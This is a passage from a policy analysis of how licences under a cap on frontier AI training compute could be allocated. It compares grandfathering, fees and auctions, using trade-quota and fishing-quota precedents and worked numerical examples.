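It is difficult to tell a genuine newcomer from a front company without asking for a track record, which newcomers lack. The American test, which required a plan and a named supplier, was easy to pass, and a third of the firms that passed it later stopped using their allowances. The European test of experience in a related business is harder to fake. For AI, a regulator could ask for smaller models that the applicant had trained below the cap, along with contracts for chips and a research team. These would be much harder to fake than an import plan. They would also exclude a capable team that had not yet raised money, so the regulator could offer a provisional licence that lapsed if the team did not have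 its chips by a set date.

A ban on resale would also have to cover training on another developer's behalf. Otherwise, a newcomer could keep its licence but train a model to an established developer's design, on that developer's chips, and hand over the finished parameters. This would repeat the garlic arrangement. The regulator would need to check who controlled the run and who could use the result. The ban should also last as long as the newcomer holds a reserved licence. EPA's ban lasted two years, after which holders could sell free allowances every year. A newcomer that stopped training should return its licence to the reserve.

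Rules on common ownership would be awkward for AI. EPA excluded any firm with any common ownership stake in another holder. Large technology companies have invested in several leading AI developers, and the chip maker Nvidia has stakes in a number of rival developers. If a training cap used EPA's test, it could exclude most well-funded newcomers, including some that were independent in practice. A test of control, based on voting rights, board seats and exclusive access to the model, would suit the industry better, although it would take longer to apply and lead to more legal disputes.

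### What a fixed fee does

A government can also let established firms keep their licences but charge for them. In the earlier sugar example, the world price is 100, the quota is 1,000 tonnes and the home price is 150. Suppose buyers want 20 tonnes more each time the price falls by 1. An importer that pays a fee of 30 needs a home price of at least 130 to cover its costs, and at that price buyers want 1,400 tonnes. With a fee of 70, the importer needs at least 170, and buyers want only 600 tonnes.

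| Fee per tonne | Licences firms could use | Licences used | Home price | Treasury | Holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 150 | 0 | 50,000 |
| 30 | 1,400 | 1,000 | 150 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 150 | 50,000 | 0 |
| 70 | 600 | 600 | 170 | 42,000 | 0 |

At a fee of 30, firms want 400 more licences than exist, so the government still has to ration them. At 70, rationing is unnecessary, but 400 licences go unused, sugar costs more than it would if the quota were filled, and the treasury collects less than it would at 50. Only a fee of 50 fills the quota without excess demand. Officials do not know that figure in advance, but an auction reveals it through firms' bids.

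A fee below the scarcity value does not by itself let newcomers in. Under grandfathering, a newcomer gets a licence only if an established holder declines to pay the fee. Suppose a holder has costs of 130 a tonne and so earns 20 from each licence it uses. It would give up the licence rather than pay a fee of 30, but only if it cannot resell. If it can, it will pay the 30 and sell the licence for 50.

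Fees discourage front companies somewhat. A fee of 30 cuts a front company's gain on each licence from 50 to 20, and the company has to find the money first, as does a small genuine newcomer.

### Europe's three-euro charge

The EU now charges 3 euros per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent for HFC quotas. The industry page *F-Gas Regulation* dates the charge from 1 January 2026. The charge is about 6,300 euros for a tonne of R-410A, or roughly 6 euros for the kilogram or so of gas in a small air conditioner. The 2026 quota is about 43 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, so the charge would raise nearly 130 million euros if firms paid for all of it.

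Firms can choose to pay for only part of the quota the Commission offers them, according to WiseTech Academy's *EU strengthens controls of fluorinated gases in international trade operations*. The Commission then redistributes the declined quota to firms that paid in full and had asked for more. This gives growing firms a way to expand, but established importers can claim the declined quota as easily as newcomers.

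The effect of the charge depends on the price of quota, which changes with the cap and with demand for the gases. At 10 euros a tonne, a front company with a quota of 6,000 tonnes would pay a charge of 18,000 euros and could still gain 42,000. At 4 euros it would gain only 6,000, which might not cover the paperwork. At 2 euros nobody would pay the charge, and the quota would go unused. It is too early to tell how many applicants the charge has put off, and the 2024 law also tightened the entry rules, so the two effects will be hard to separate.

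A fixed charge would be harder to set for AI training, because the value of a licence would differ so much between developers. Suppose a government offers five frontier runs at 300 million dollars each, and only three developers expect to earn more than that from a run. Two runs would go unused for the year, and newcomers would probably be the first to drop out. At 100 million, eight developers might apply, and the government would again have to choose among them. If the charge were linked to revenue from the finished model, like the American government's share of chip sales to China, a newcomer would pay less at the start. But this would not reduce the queue much, because a developer that earned nothing from its model would pay nothing.

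## Which AI developers would gain or lose access under each rule?

The best public guide to developers' past compute is a set of outside estimates, mostly for the largest American companies.

### Who uses the chips, and who owns them

The research group Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). These are the median estimates for December 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), in thousands, next to the chips each parent company owned:

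| Developer | Chips used | 90% range | Share of the five | Chips the company owned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 28% | Very few |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 26% | About 5,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 19% | Very few |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | 16% | About 2,300 |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 | 10% | Most of what it used |

OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any chips because they rent them from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders cannot see how Google and Meta split their chips between frontier models, cloud customers and products such as social media feeds.

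Developers' positions have changed since December 2025. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. SpaceX has also agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). On the December 2025 figures, that deal would cut SpaceX's compute use by almost half and raise Anthropic's by a quarter.

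The list omits Amazon, although it has one of the world's largest fleets of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of all AI compute at the end of 2025. Other companies use much of Amazon's share. Its Indiana campus held about 500,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic, and outsiders know little about how much compute Amazon uses for its own models. The list also omits the French developer Mistral and all the Chinese laboratories.

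ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, from a count of chips that includes smuggled ones and those that Chinese firms rent from Western clouds. A second estimate, based on the work that Chinese AI systems do, came to 2.8 million. Both are less than OpenAI and Anthropic's combined use at the end of 2025, and neither shows how much each Chinese laboratory has. Two smaller developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Over a year, MiniMax spent 141 million dollars on compute for research and development, and Z.ai spent 216 million. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* calculates that Anthropic's compute spending in one year was more than ten times that of the two companies combined.

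### What a frontier run costs

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of a run with a simple formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × share of peak reached) × price per chip-hour

The pre-training estimates assume a chip that has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, runs at 15 to 35 per cent of that speed and costs 1.50 to 3 dollars an hour. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then cost between 120 and 560 million dollars, and a run of 10²⁵ a tenth as much. Chip rents rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, so the upper half of the range is probably closer to current prices. Even 560 million dollars is less than 6 per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter.

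AI developers spend far more on the work around a final training run than on the run itself. OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6 per cent paid for the final training of models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the public never saw. Final training took 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. Denain and Wu expected companies following the leaders to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy what already works, but three companies are too few to confirm this.

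### How the measure changes the shares

Suppose a government had 1,000 licences to divide between OpenAI and Anthropic alone:

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Chips used, December 2025 | 594 | 406 |
| Cloud bills, 2025 | About 710 | About 290 |
| Compute spending, 2026 | About 560 | About 440 |

Press reports put Anthropic's 2025 cloud bill at just over 40 per cent of OpenAI's, but Anthropic ended the year with more than two thirds as many chips, so its use probably rose sharply towards December. The 2026 row is rougher and overstates Anthropic's share, because it compares Anthropic's third-quarter pace with the 50 billion dollars that OpenAI expected to spend over the whole year. Each company would prefer the row that gave it the larger share.

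Spending also depends on the price a company pays. *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), from the Chinese business site 钛媒体, reports that Anthropic spent 9.9 billion dollars in the third quarter, 5 billion of it on short-term capacity that cost much more than the same capacity under a long contract. If short-term chips cost twice as much, a company that planned badly would earn twice the licences for the same training. Chip counts avoid this problem but include chips used to answer customers' questions, a task that took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

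Dividing a cap on operations according to developers' past operations would leave efficient developers with small shares, though operations may seem the natural measure. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to IT之家, and Kaplan's figure of under 10²⁶ operations for most 2026 Claude models is consistent with that. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov noted that the largest Claude models could still have taken more.

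Grandfathering can penalise the more efficient developer. Suppose developer P trains a model with 10²⁶ operations and developer Q needs 3 × 10²⁶ to train one just as good. Dividing a cap of 4 × 10²⁶ in proportion to past operations gives each of them one run, as before. If Q then learns P's methods, from publications or from staff who change jobs, Q's licence covers three runs while P's still covers one.

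Access would also depend on which operations officials count. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet performed almost identically on Anthropic's measure of pre-training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on its index of overall ability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A base that counted only pre-training would give no credit for the later training behind that gain.

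Whether MiniMax or Z.ai received more would depend on which spending the rule counted. Z.ai spent 50% more than MiniMax on research compute, but MiniMax spent more on final training runs, about $32 million against $27 million. A large part of MiniMax's figure went on the video generator Hailuo 02 and its family of models, and without them the figure drops to about $17 million. Officials who left video out of the definition of "frontier model" would therefore decide which developer got more, perhaps without realising it.

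### Six developers and five runs

In this invented example, a government caps frontier training at 100 units a year. A frontier run takes 20 units, so the cap allows five runs, and a developer with 19 units cannot do a run. Developers A to E have trained before, and developer N is new.

| Developer | Past share (%) | Profit from a first run | Profit from a second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 6 |
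| B | 25 | 9 | – |
| C | 20 | 7 | – |
| D | 10 | 5 | – |
| E | 5 | 4 | – |
| N | 0 | 8 | – |

The profit is what a developer would earn after paying for chips and staff but before paying for a licence.

If licences are allocated by history and can't be traded, A gets 40 units and does two runs. B gets 25 and C gets 20, so they do one each. D and E get too little to do any. B's spare 5 units and the 15 held by D and E would be enough for one more run, but they can't be combined. The four runs bring in 10 + 6 + 9 + 7 = 32.

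In an auction, the government sells five licences of 20 units at a single price, equal to the highest losing bid. A developer that wants one run has no reason to bid less than the run is worth, because its bid decides whether it wins but not what it pays. The winning bids are A's 10, B's 9, N's 8, C's 7 and A's 6. D's bid of 5 loses and sets the price. The treasury collects 25 and the runs bring in 40. N takes the run that was going unused, so no established developer loses one.

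Unlike the other developers, A bids for two licences. It earns 16 from its two runs, pays 10 and keeps 6. If it had bid for only one, D would have won the fifth licence, E's bid of 4 would have set the price, and A would still have kept 6. With slightly different numbers, A would have kept more by bidding for only one.

**History with free trade.** N buys 5 units from B, 10 from D and 5 from E. The same five runs go ahead as in the auction, as the independence property implies. If 20 units again cost 5, the licences are worth 25 in total, all of which stays with the established developers. A's share is 10, B's 6.25, C's 5, D's 2.50 and E's 1.25.

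But N needs three separate deals, and any seller could hold out for more once N had the other units. If the deals fell through, N could still offer A between 6 and 8 for its second run. Four developers would then train one model each, the total would be 34, and the 20 spare units would go unused.

Suppose the government reserves 10 units for the newcomer, N, divides the other 90 by past use and bans trade. A gets 36 units, B 22.5 and C 18. A loses its second run, C is 2 units short of a run, and N has only half the units it needs. Only A and B train, and total earnings fall to 19. With a reserve of 20, A gets 32 units and B and N get 20 each, so three developers train and earn 27. That is still less than the 32 earned without a reserve, because taking the reserve from everyone in proportion broke up two runs to create one.

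The government could find N's 20 units with less loss by giving established developers only whole runs and putting the fragments into the reserve. A would get two runs, B and C would get one each, and the leftover 20 units would go to N, bringing its total to 40 without any trade. In a real cap the fragments would seldom add up to exactly the amount needed, and D and E would object to losing their shares.

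If N can raise only 4 in cash, it loses the auction even though its run is worth 8. D wins the fifth licence with a bid of 5, the price falls to 4, and the total is 37. Real developers differ greatly in how much they can spend. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at a yearly rate of more than 40 billion dollars in August 2026 and Anthropic's at 65 billion by the end of July. A startup without revenue would have to borrow against a model it had not yet trained.

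Two other methods from the trade record give odd results here. If every developer asks for the units it can use, the requests total 140, and a proportional cut leaves A with 28.6 and the others with 14.3 each, so only one run goes ahead. If all six inflate their requests to 100, each gets 16.7 and nobody can train. A lottery for five whole runs, with one ticket per developer, averages about 36, and the worst draw, in which A loses, gives 33.

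| Rule | Who trains | Runs | Total profit and revenue | Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History, no trade | A (two), B, C | 4 | 32 | 0 |
| History, free trade | A (two), B, C, N | 5 | 40 | 0 |
| Auction | A (two), B, C, N | 5 | 40 | 25 |
| Auction, N short of cash | A (two), B, C, D | 5 | 37 | 20 |
| History, reserve of 10, no trade | A, B | 2 | 19 | 0 |
| History, reserve of 20, no trade | A, B, N | 3 | 27 | 0 |
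| Whole runs, fragments to N | A (two), B, C, N | 5 | 40 | 0 |
| Licence on demand, no trade | A | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Lottery for whole runs | Five of the six | 5 | About 36 | 0 |

Most of the loss in the bad rows comes from licences too small to use rather than from choosing the wrong developer. Replacing N with D lowers the total by 3, whereas the reserve of 10 lowers it by 13.

### The smallest useful licence

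How much of the cap grandfathering wastes depends on the size of a training run relative to the cap. If A to E hold the same shares but a run takes 25 units, only A and B can train, and they manage one run each out of a possible four. At 10 units a run, the five developers manage nine runs out of ten, and at 5 units they manage all twenty. Better algorithms reduce the size of run needed to reach a given level of ability, so licences that were too small for a good model in the first year of a cap might be enough for one in the third. They might still be too small for a frontier run, since developers with bigger licences would benefit from the same algorithms.

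The minimum licence also depends on what the cap covers. If it covered research as well as final runs, a developer that spent like OpenAI in 2024 would need about ten times the compute budget of its final run. One that spent like Z.ai would need eight times, and one like MiniMax between four and five. The multiples would be lower if measured in operations rather than spending, because chips sit idle more during experiments. A minimum based on OpenAI's spending would give followers more than they needed, while one based on MiniMax's might leave a pioneer unable to experiment.

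With the real shares from the end of 2025, a cap of 100 units and a run of 20 produce a strange result:

| Company | Units by chips used | Runs | Units by chips owned | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28.4 | 1 | About 0 | 0 |
| Google | 25.8 | 1 | 64 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 19.4 | 0 | About 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 16.3 | 0 | 29 | 1 |
| SpaceX | 10.0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

If licences are allocated by use, Anthropic falls 0.6 of a unit short of a run, and three of the five runs do not take place unless the companies can trade. If they are allocated by ownership, Google gets three runs and the two largest renters get none. The ownership calculation leaves out Amazon and Microsoft, whose fleets would take a large part of the total. It credits SpaceX with about 550,000 chips, the size of its two Memphis data centres. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, xAI, which SpaceX has since bought, was the only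 major specialist AI developer that owned most of its chips.

Small errors in the records matter a great deal for a company near the minimum. Dean and Larsen think that strict auditing could hold the error in a company's reported compute to about 6 per cent, even if the company tried to cheat. That might be tolerable under a percentage cap. But in the invented example, C has exactly 20 units, and a 6 per cent error against it would leave 18.8, too few for a run. C could spend a lot on lawyers to dispute the missing 1.2 units.

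Licences for whole runs would avoid much of this, but they need an official size for a run. If that size were 10²⁶ operations, P in the earlier example would need one licence and Q would need three. This would at least give Q a reason to copy P's methods.

### What the example leaves out

The example exaggerates the waste under grandfathering, because D could use its 10 units to train a smaller model that some customers would buy. The profits in the example are also fixed, whatever rivals do. In reality, each new competitor would lower the others' earnings, and the established developers might pay to keep N out.

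Keeping N from winning a licence at auction would be expensive for A. N's bid is the third highest, so A would have to win four of the five licences at a price of 8 each. It has no use for the last two, so it would pay 32 for runs that earn it 16 and end up 22 worse off than if it had bid normally. A limit of two licences per bidder would rule this out. Under grandfathering, established developers could keep N out by refusing to sell, which would cost them only the 5 that N would have paid.

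#### Rented chips

A licence is of little use to a developer that cannot get chips. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that even Anthropic lists this risk in its share prospectus, because its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also competitors that could "prioritize their own compute needs". These suppliers have also invested in Anthropic and buy its products. Anthropic has committed to between $542 billion and $567 billion of future compute, and is leasing its own data centres to depend less on these suppliers.

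A newcomer would have none of that bargaining power. A cloud provider that had lost the auction to it could charge it more for licensed training, or withhold chips until the licence expired. N's bid of 8 in the example depends on chips being available at the going rate. If N expected a rival cloud provider to take 4 of that, it would bid 4 and lose, just as it does when it is short of cash. Google owns its chips, so it would not have to lower its bid for this reason.

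#### Foreign developers

The example has one government and a closed list of developers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. If an international cap of five runs followed those shares, the United States would get enough for three runs, with 12 units left over. China would get enough for half a run, and the rest of the world together would get slightly less than one run's worth.

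China would have good reason to reject a division of licences by past compute, which would turn the effect of American export controls into a permanent quota. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, finds that Chinese laboratories have narrowed the gap with the best Western models despite having much less compute. A cap set by one country raises a different problem, because Chinese firms rent chips from Western clouds. The licence requirement could depend on where the company is based or where the data centre is. If it depended on the company, a foreign customer of an American data centre might need no licence.

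#### Open-weight developers and universities

Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights so that anyone can run and adapt them. Luong counts more than 100,000 models that others have built on Alibaba's Qwen series. A developer collects little of the benefit from such models, so its bid in an auction would reflect little of it.

Suppose an open-weight developer, O, earns 3 from a run while other people gain 10 from using the model. The run is worth 13, more than any other in the example, but O bids at most 3 and loses even to E. Allocation by past use would hardly help O if it had trained on small budgets. To get a licence, O would need a reserve or a public body willing to pay for it. Officials would then have to judge how much a free model was worth and whether it was safe to release, which they would not have to do in an auction of ordinary licences.

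A university with no record of frontier training would get no licence under grandfathering, and in an auction it would have little to sell to fund a bid. Even a free licence would not help much, because a run of 10²⁶ operations would still need chips worth $120 million to $560 million. Most academic research needs far less compute than a frontier run, so the cap would not cover it. Universities would probably gain more from access to the licensed models for testing than from licences.

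#### Next year's base

If a government updated the base period each year, the first allocation would shape the later ones. After a year of allocation by history without trade, A would have used 40 units, B and C 20 each, and D and E none. The next year's shares would be 50 for A and 25 each for B and C, which would again produce four runs and leave 20 units idle. D and E would receive no units that year or in any later year.

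Now suppose the government auctions the licences once and then renews them free for three more years. Each bidder would base its bid on four years of profit. If nothing else changed, D would bid 20 instead of 5, and the treasury would collect 100 at once, the same total as from four yearly auctions at 25 each, ignoring interest. But N would have to raise 20 before selling anything, and a developer founded in the second year would have to wait three years or buy a licence from a holder.

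A developer also needs a public record to plan for any of this. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that laboratories regularly publish how they allocate their compute and let outside evaluators check. If others joined in, a regulator could set a base period from figures already public.

### Who would gain and who would lose

The outcomes below are inferences from the example and the trade record. They assume that the cap is binding and that a training run uses a large part of it.

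| Rule | Large record | Small record | Well-funded newcomer | Newcomer short of cash | Open-weight developers and universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History, no trade | Keeps most of its runs, free | Too little for a run | Shut out | Shut out | Shut out, or a small share |
| History, free trade | Keeps its runs or sells at a profit | Sells its share or buys up to a full run | In, if holders will sell | Shut out | Mostly shut out; can sell any share |
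| History with a fee | Keeps its runs but pays part of their value | Probably declines to pay for a share it cannot use | In only if a holder drops out and licences reopen | Shut out | Shut out |
| Auction with a limit per bidder | Probably in, at a price | In only if it outbids others | In, if it can also get chips | Shut out unless lenders back it | Shut out unless someone pays for them |
| Reserve smaller than a run | May lose a run | May fall below a run | No run unless it can buy more | No run | No run |
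| Reserve of a full run or more | May lose a run | May fall below a run | Competes for the reserve | In if officials use a lottery and chips are available | In only if the rules name them |
| First come, first served | In, with chips ready | In, if it moves fast | Probably too late | Too late | Too late |
| Licence on demand, no trade | Cut, perhaps to one run | Cut below a run | Cut below a run | Cut below a run | Cut below a run |
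| Lottery for whole runs | May lose its place | Same chance as the largest | Same chance | Same chance, if it can pay for chips | Same chance, if someone pays for chips |

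## Is there a good case for favouring the developers already at the frontier?

Free licences based on past compute would suit the largest developers and shut out most others. Established importers have defended the same arrangement for decades, mostly because they profit from it. But some economists defend grandfathering as fair or efficient, and frontier AI adds safety arguments that did not arise with cheese quotas.

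### Investments made before the cap

Companies that ordered chips before anyone proposed a cap broke no rule. Anthropic alone has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to future compute. If a government then sold the right to train on those chips, the company would in a sense pay for them twice, and investors might demand higher returns in any industry that seemed likely to be capped next.

This is a good argument for compensation, but the sum it justifies is fairly small, because chips keep most of their value when training stops. If a developer has contracted for 100 million chip-hours at 2 dollars each, and after the cap can rent them out for only 1.50, it loses 50 million dollars. In the earlier example of the chip maker, a licence was worth 8 dollars per training hour, so free licences for the same hours would be worth 800 million. The developer also loses the profit it hoped to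 make from training, but nobody had promised it an unregulated market.

The claim also weakens as the chips age. If companies write off their chips over five years, a government could cut the share of free licences by a fifth of its original level each year and owe nothing for the old chips at the end.

The timing of the investment also matters. *Grandfathering with Anticipation* examines firms that expect a future market in rights to a natural resource. This expectation changes how much they extract before the market exists, and the distortion is worst when they expect grandfathering. A government that honoured every chip order placed up to the day its law passed would reward the companies that had rushed to buy.

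Iceland's fishing quotas show how temporary protection can become unfair when it is made permanent. The quotas went to people who had fished in the early 1980s. In 2007 the UN Human Rights Committee, ruling on a complaint by two fishermen, found that the system breached the principle of equality. The committee accepted that the division might have been reasonable as a temporary measure, but objected that holders could later sell or lease rights they no longer used instead of returning them to the state for others. The neighbouring Faroe Islands worried about a similar ruling, according to Danielsen's *Fishing for Sustainability* (2020).

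### The economists' case from fisheries

Governments have usually divided fishing quotas by past catches. Anderson, Arnason and Libecap (2010) give the fullest economic defence of this practice in *Efficiency Advantages of Grandfathering in Rights-Based Fisheries Management*. They argue that fishers create much of the rent from fish by finding new grounds, improving their methods and developing markets, and that fishers will do less of this if the state takes the proceeds. Economists who favour auctions often treat the rent as a gift of nature, which the state can take without changing anyone's behaviour.

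Their model works through the cost of borrowing. Suppose a company has 100 million dollars and receives a free licence worth 400 million. It is worth 500 million. If it had to pay 380 million for the licence at auction, it would be worth 120 million, and lenders would charge it more because they could recover less if it failed. The company spends on research up to the point where

c(i, W) = f(i) × π ÷ r

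The left side is the cost of a little more research, which rises as the company's wealth W falls. The right side is the improvement that research brings, f(i), multiplied by yearly profit π and divided by the interest rate r. If profit is 100 million a year, the interest rate is 10 per cent and a project would permanently raise profit by 1 per cent, the project is worth 10 million today. A rich company that can do the project for 9 million will go ahead, but a poorer one whose more expensive loans raise the cost to 11 million will not.

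Anderson and colleagues also expect a settled group of holders to cooperate. In Chignik, Alaska, 77 to 87 of the 100 holders of salmon permits formed a cooperative between 2002 and 2004. They sent out only about a quarter of their boats, lengthened the season by 48 per cent and improved the quality of the fish. In New Zealand, the price of a right to catch a tonne of abalone rose from about NZ$33,000 to NZ$320,000 in the five years to 1993, after the government gave divers tradable shares and the divers began to invest in boats and fish farming.

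These cases show that secure rights are better than a scramble for fish, but not that free rights are better than purchased ones. A diver who had bought a permanent share at auction would have had the same reason to look after the stock. Anderson and colleagues admit that they had no comparable fisheries where rights had been allocated differently.

The argument is even weaker for AI. Its proponents accept that the effect is smaller for large, diversified companies, so it would hardly affect Google and Meta. It would be strongest for a young developer with little cash, which gets nothing under grandfathering. A government that accepted the argument should give free licences to newcomers.

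The purpose of a training cap may also make the benefit a drawback. Fisheries ministers want fishers to become more productive within a fixed catch. But a government that capped compute to slow AI down would not want licence holders to spend their savings on better algorithms, which would let them train stronger models with the same number of operations. If it wanted only to save electricity, it would welcome the extra research.

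### When governments auctioned fishing rights

Russia's experience of auctioning fishing quotas in its Far East from 2001 gives some support to Anderson and colleagues. According to *Fish quota auctions in the Russian Far East* (Anferova, Vetemaa and Hannesson, 2005), the state sold much less of the catch than planned but still earned a substantial income. The industry's profits fell and its debts grew. The government abandoned the auctions in 2004, partly under pressure from the industry.

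The auctions were meant to move money from the industry to the state, so the lower profits are unsurprising. Illegal fishing was a more serious problem. Anferova and colleagues think the auctions arguably increased it, because some firms bought quotas as cover for larger, poorly monitored catches. An AI developer deep in debt, with a licence for one run and enough chips for three, would be similarly tempted to exceed its licence. An auction therefore needs reliable inspection from the first day.

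Russia later auctioned quotas again, this time for crab. In October 2019, bne IntelliNews' *New players pour $2bn into Russian crab auctions* reported the sale of quotas worth 142 billion roubles, the entry of new companies, and complaints that the change favoured big companies.

From 2001, Estonia auctioned part of its fishing rights each year and allocated the rest by past use (Vetemaa, Eero and Hannesson, 2002, *The Estonian fisheries*). All rights shrank by 10 per cent a year, so a firm that started with 100 tonnes and bought nothing would have 90 after one year and 48 after seven. This gives established firms time to adjust and leaves a little room for newcomers every year. Estonia gave up the auctions too, and Anderson and colleagues report that the results were unsatisfactory.

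Tradable rights did not keep small Estonian operators in business either. The OECD's *Estonian Fisheries and Aquaculture Sector 2009* (2009) counts 143 trawlers between 12 and 40 metres long in 2001 and 62 in 2007, and attributes the fall to tradable quotas and low profits. Estonia also charges up to 4 per cent of the previous year's gross revenue for the right to fish.

#### The Faroe Islands

The Faroe Islands, where fish made up about half of exports, ran some of the largest auctions ever held relative to the size of an economy. In 2007 the government cancelled all fishing licences with ten years' notice. It sold a tenth of the quota for the main species in trial auctions in 2016 and larger amounts in 2017, when they raised 0.8 per cent of GDP. A new law then made auctions permanent. The Government of the Faroe Islands (2018) announced that it would sell 15 per cent of the mackerel and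 herring quotas. According to Faroese Seafood's *The new Faroese Act on the Management of Marine Resources*, buyers could bid for rights lasting one, three or eight years, and most of the quota still went to past holders.

Established companies used their position in these auctions. Laksá's *Distributing Resources* (2019) describes the 2016 sale of 1,200 tonnes of cod and similar fish in Russian waters, in 24 lots. Two weeks after the government announced the design, the largest quota holder said on national radio that it would win all the quota at any price. The only serious challenger pushed the price to an average of 3.4 kroner a kilogram over the first 18 lots, won none and gave up. The last six lots went for about 1.5 kroner a kilogram. Laksá suggests that by then too little quota remained for the challenger to run a profitable operation. The next year the challenger bid on only two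 of 11 lots.

In the 2017 mackerel auction, Laksá found signs that bidders had agreed to take turns. Six of the seven bidders won lots. Five of them took turns outbidding the sixth, and nearly all the lots after the second sold for between 3.09 and 3.12 kroner.

The large holder could make its threat partly because it already had free quota and the boats to use it. Auctioning a small part of a training cap while giving away the rest would hand established developers a similar advantage. Selling whole runs by sealed bid, with a limit per company, would make the radio trick much harder. The consultancy Auctionomics (2021) recommended auctions for fishing quotas in Chile, and its stated aims included easy bidding to encourage entry and limits on concentration. Auctionomics sells auction designs, so its optimism is unsurprising, but the Faroese sales lacked both features.

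After a change of government, the Faroese parliament abolished the auctions in December 2019. Danielsen reports that the industry had opposed the reform, and quotes an earlier study on vessel owners' power to block any system that threatened their rights.

### Buying support for a cap

A government may have to favour established firms if they could otherwise block the cap. Free licences turn some opponents into supporters, and a cap with an imperfect allocation may well be better than no cap.

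The government can compensate developers already at the frontier without giving them all their licences free. Suppose a developer earns 30 before the cap. Under the cap it trains less but charges more, and it earns 40 before paying for licences. Licences cost it 25 at auction, which leaves 15. To bring it back to 30, the government has to give it licences worth 15, or 60 per cent of what it needs. If it got them all free, it would end up with 40, which is 10 more than before the cap.

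A small share of free permits can be enough to compensate incumbents. The economists Goulder, Hafstead and Dworsky (2010) estimated that, in an American carbon market, giving away less than 15 per cent of the allowances would generally prevent profit losses in the industries that stood to lose most. This is because those industries could pass much of the cost on to customers. European power companies also passed on the cost, and made windfall profits from free allowances.

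Some governments have later withdrawn free permits. Most EU power companies lost theirs in 2013, at the start of a new trading period. A 2023 reform set a timetable for ending free permits by 2034 for steel, cement and a few other goods, as a charge on the carbon in imports replaces them. A group of north-eastern American states auctioned about nine tenths of the permits from the start, when their carbon market for power plants opened in 2009. Those permits cost only a few dollars a ton, so the companies had less reason to object.

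In other cases the holders kept or regained at least some of their rights. American sugar shares are still based on trade from the 1970s, Swiss meat processors recovered half of their old quotas after ten years, and the Faroese fleet outlasted both its ten years' notice and the auctions. The notice did not help much, perhaps because the Faroese government had cancelled the old rights without deciding what would replace them. The EU, by contrast, had written the next step into law before the free allowances ran out.

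If a government needed to win support for a training cap, it could therefore give free licences for a fixed term and set the date of the first auction and the yearly cut in the same law. A formula based on training would still give nothing to chip makers and cloud providers, which are among the companies with most to lose and could oppose a cap as strongly as any developer. Large developers might want a cap with free licences because it would shut out their rivals. Their support would then be easy to win, but it would be weak evidence that the terms were good for anyone else.

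### Fewer developers to watch

The first safety argument is that a regulator can inspect a few developers more closely than many. With 60 inspectors, it can assign 12 to each of five developers, but only three to each of 20. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for regulating the few companies that spend most on AI research, rather than individual models. It points out that much of the danger depends on the company as a whole, including how it uses its models internally and how it guards its secrets. A regulator taking this approach would need time to get to know each company, and it would already know the established developers.

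Fewer competitors might also feel less pressure to hurry. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race between teams that can each trade caution for speed. In their model, adding teams can raise the danger, particularly when risk-taking matters more than skill in winning. They assume that only the first team to finish wins anything. Where several companies sell similar AI systems, the second to finish still earns something, so the pressure is lower but still present.

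Both are arguments for having few developers, and the cap already keeps the number fairly low. In the worked example with five runs, three developers trained when licences were allocated by past compute and could not be traded, and four trained when licences were auctioned. A government that thought four was too many could sell fewer runs. It would not have to give them away or reserve them for the companies with the most past compute.

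Another objection to having few developers is that it could concentrate power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could help a small group seize control of a state. Leaders have always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order, and AI systems could replace them. One danger they describe is that a few people get exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Permanent free licences would help keep that access in the same hands. An auction without purchase limits could also concentrate access if one company bought most of the training runs.

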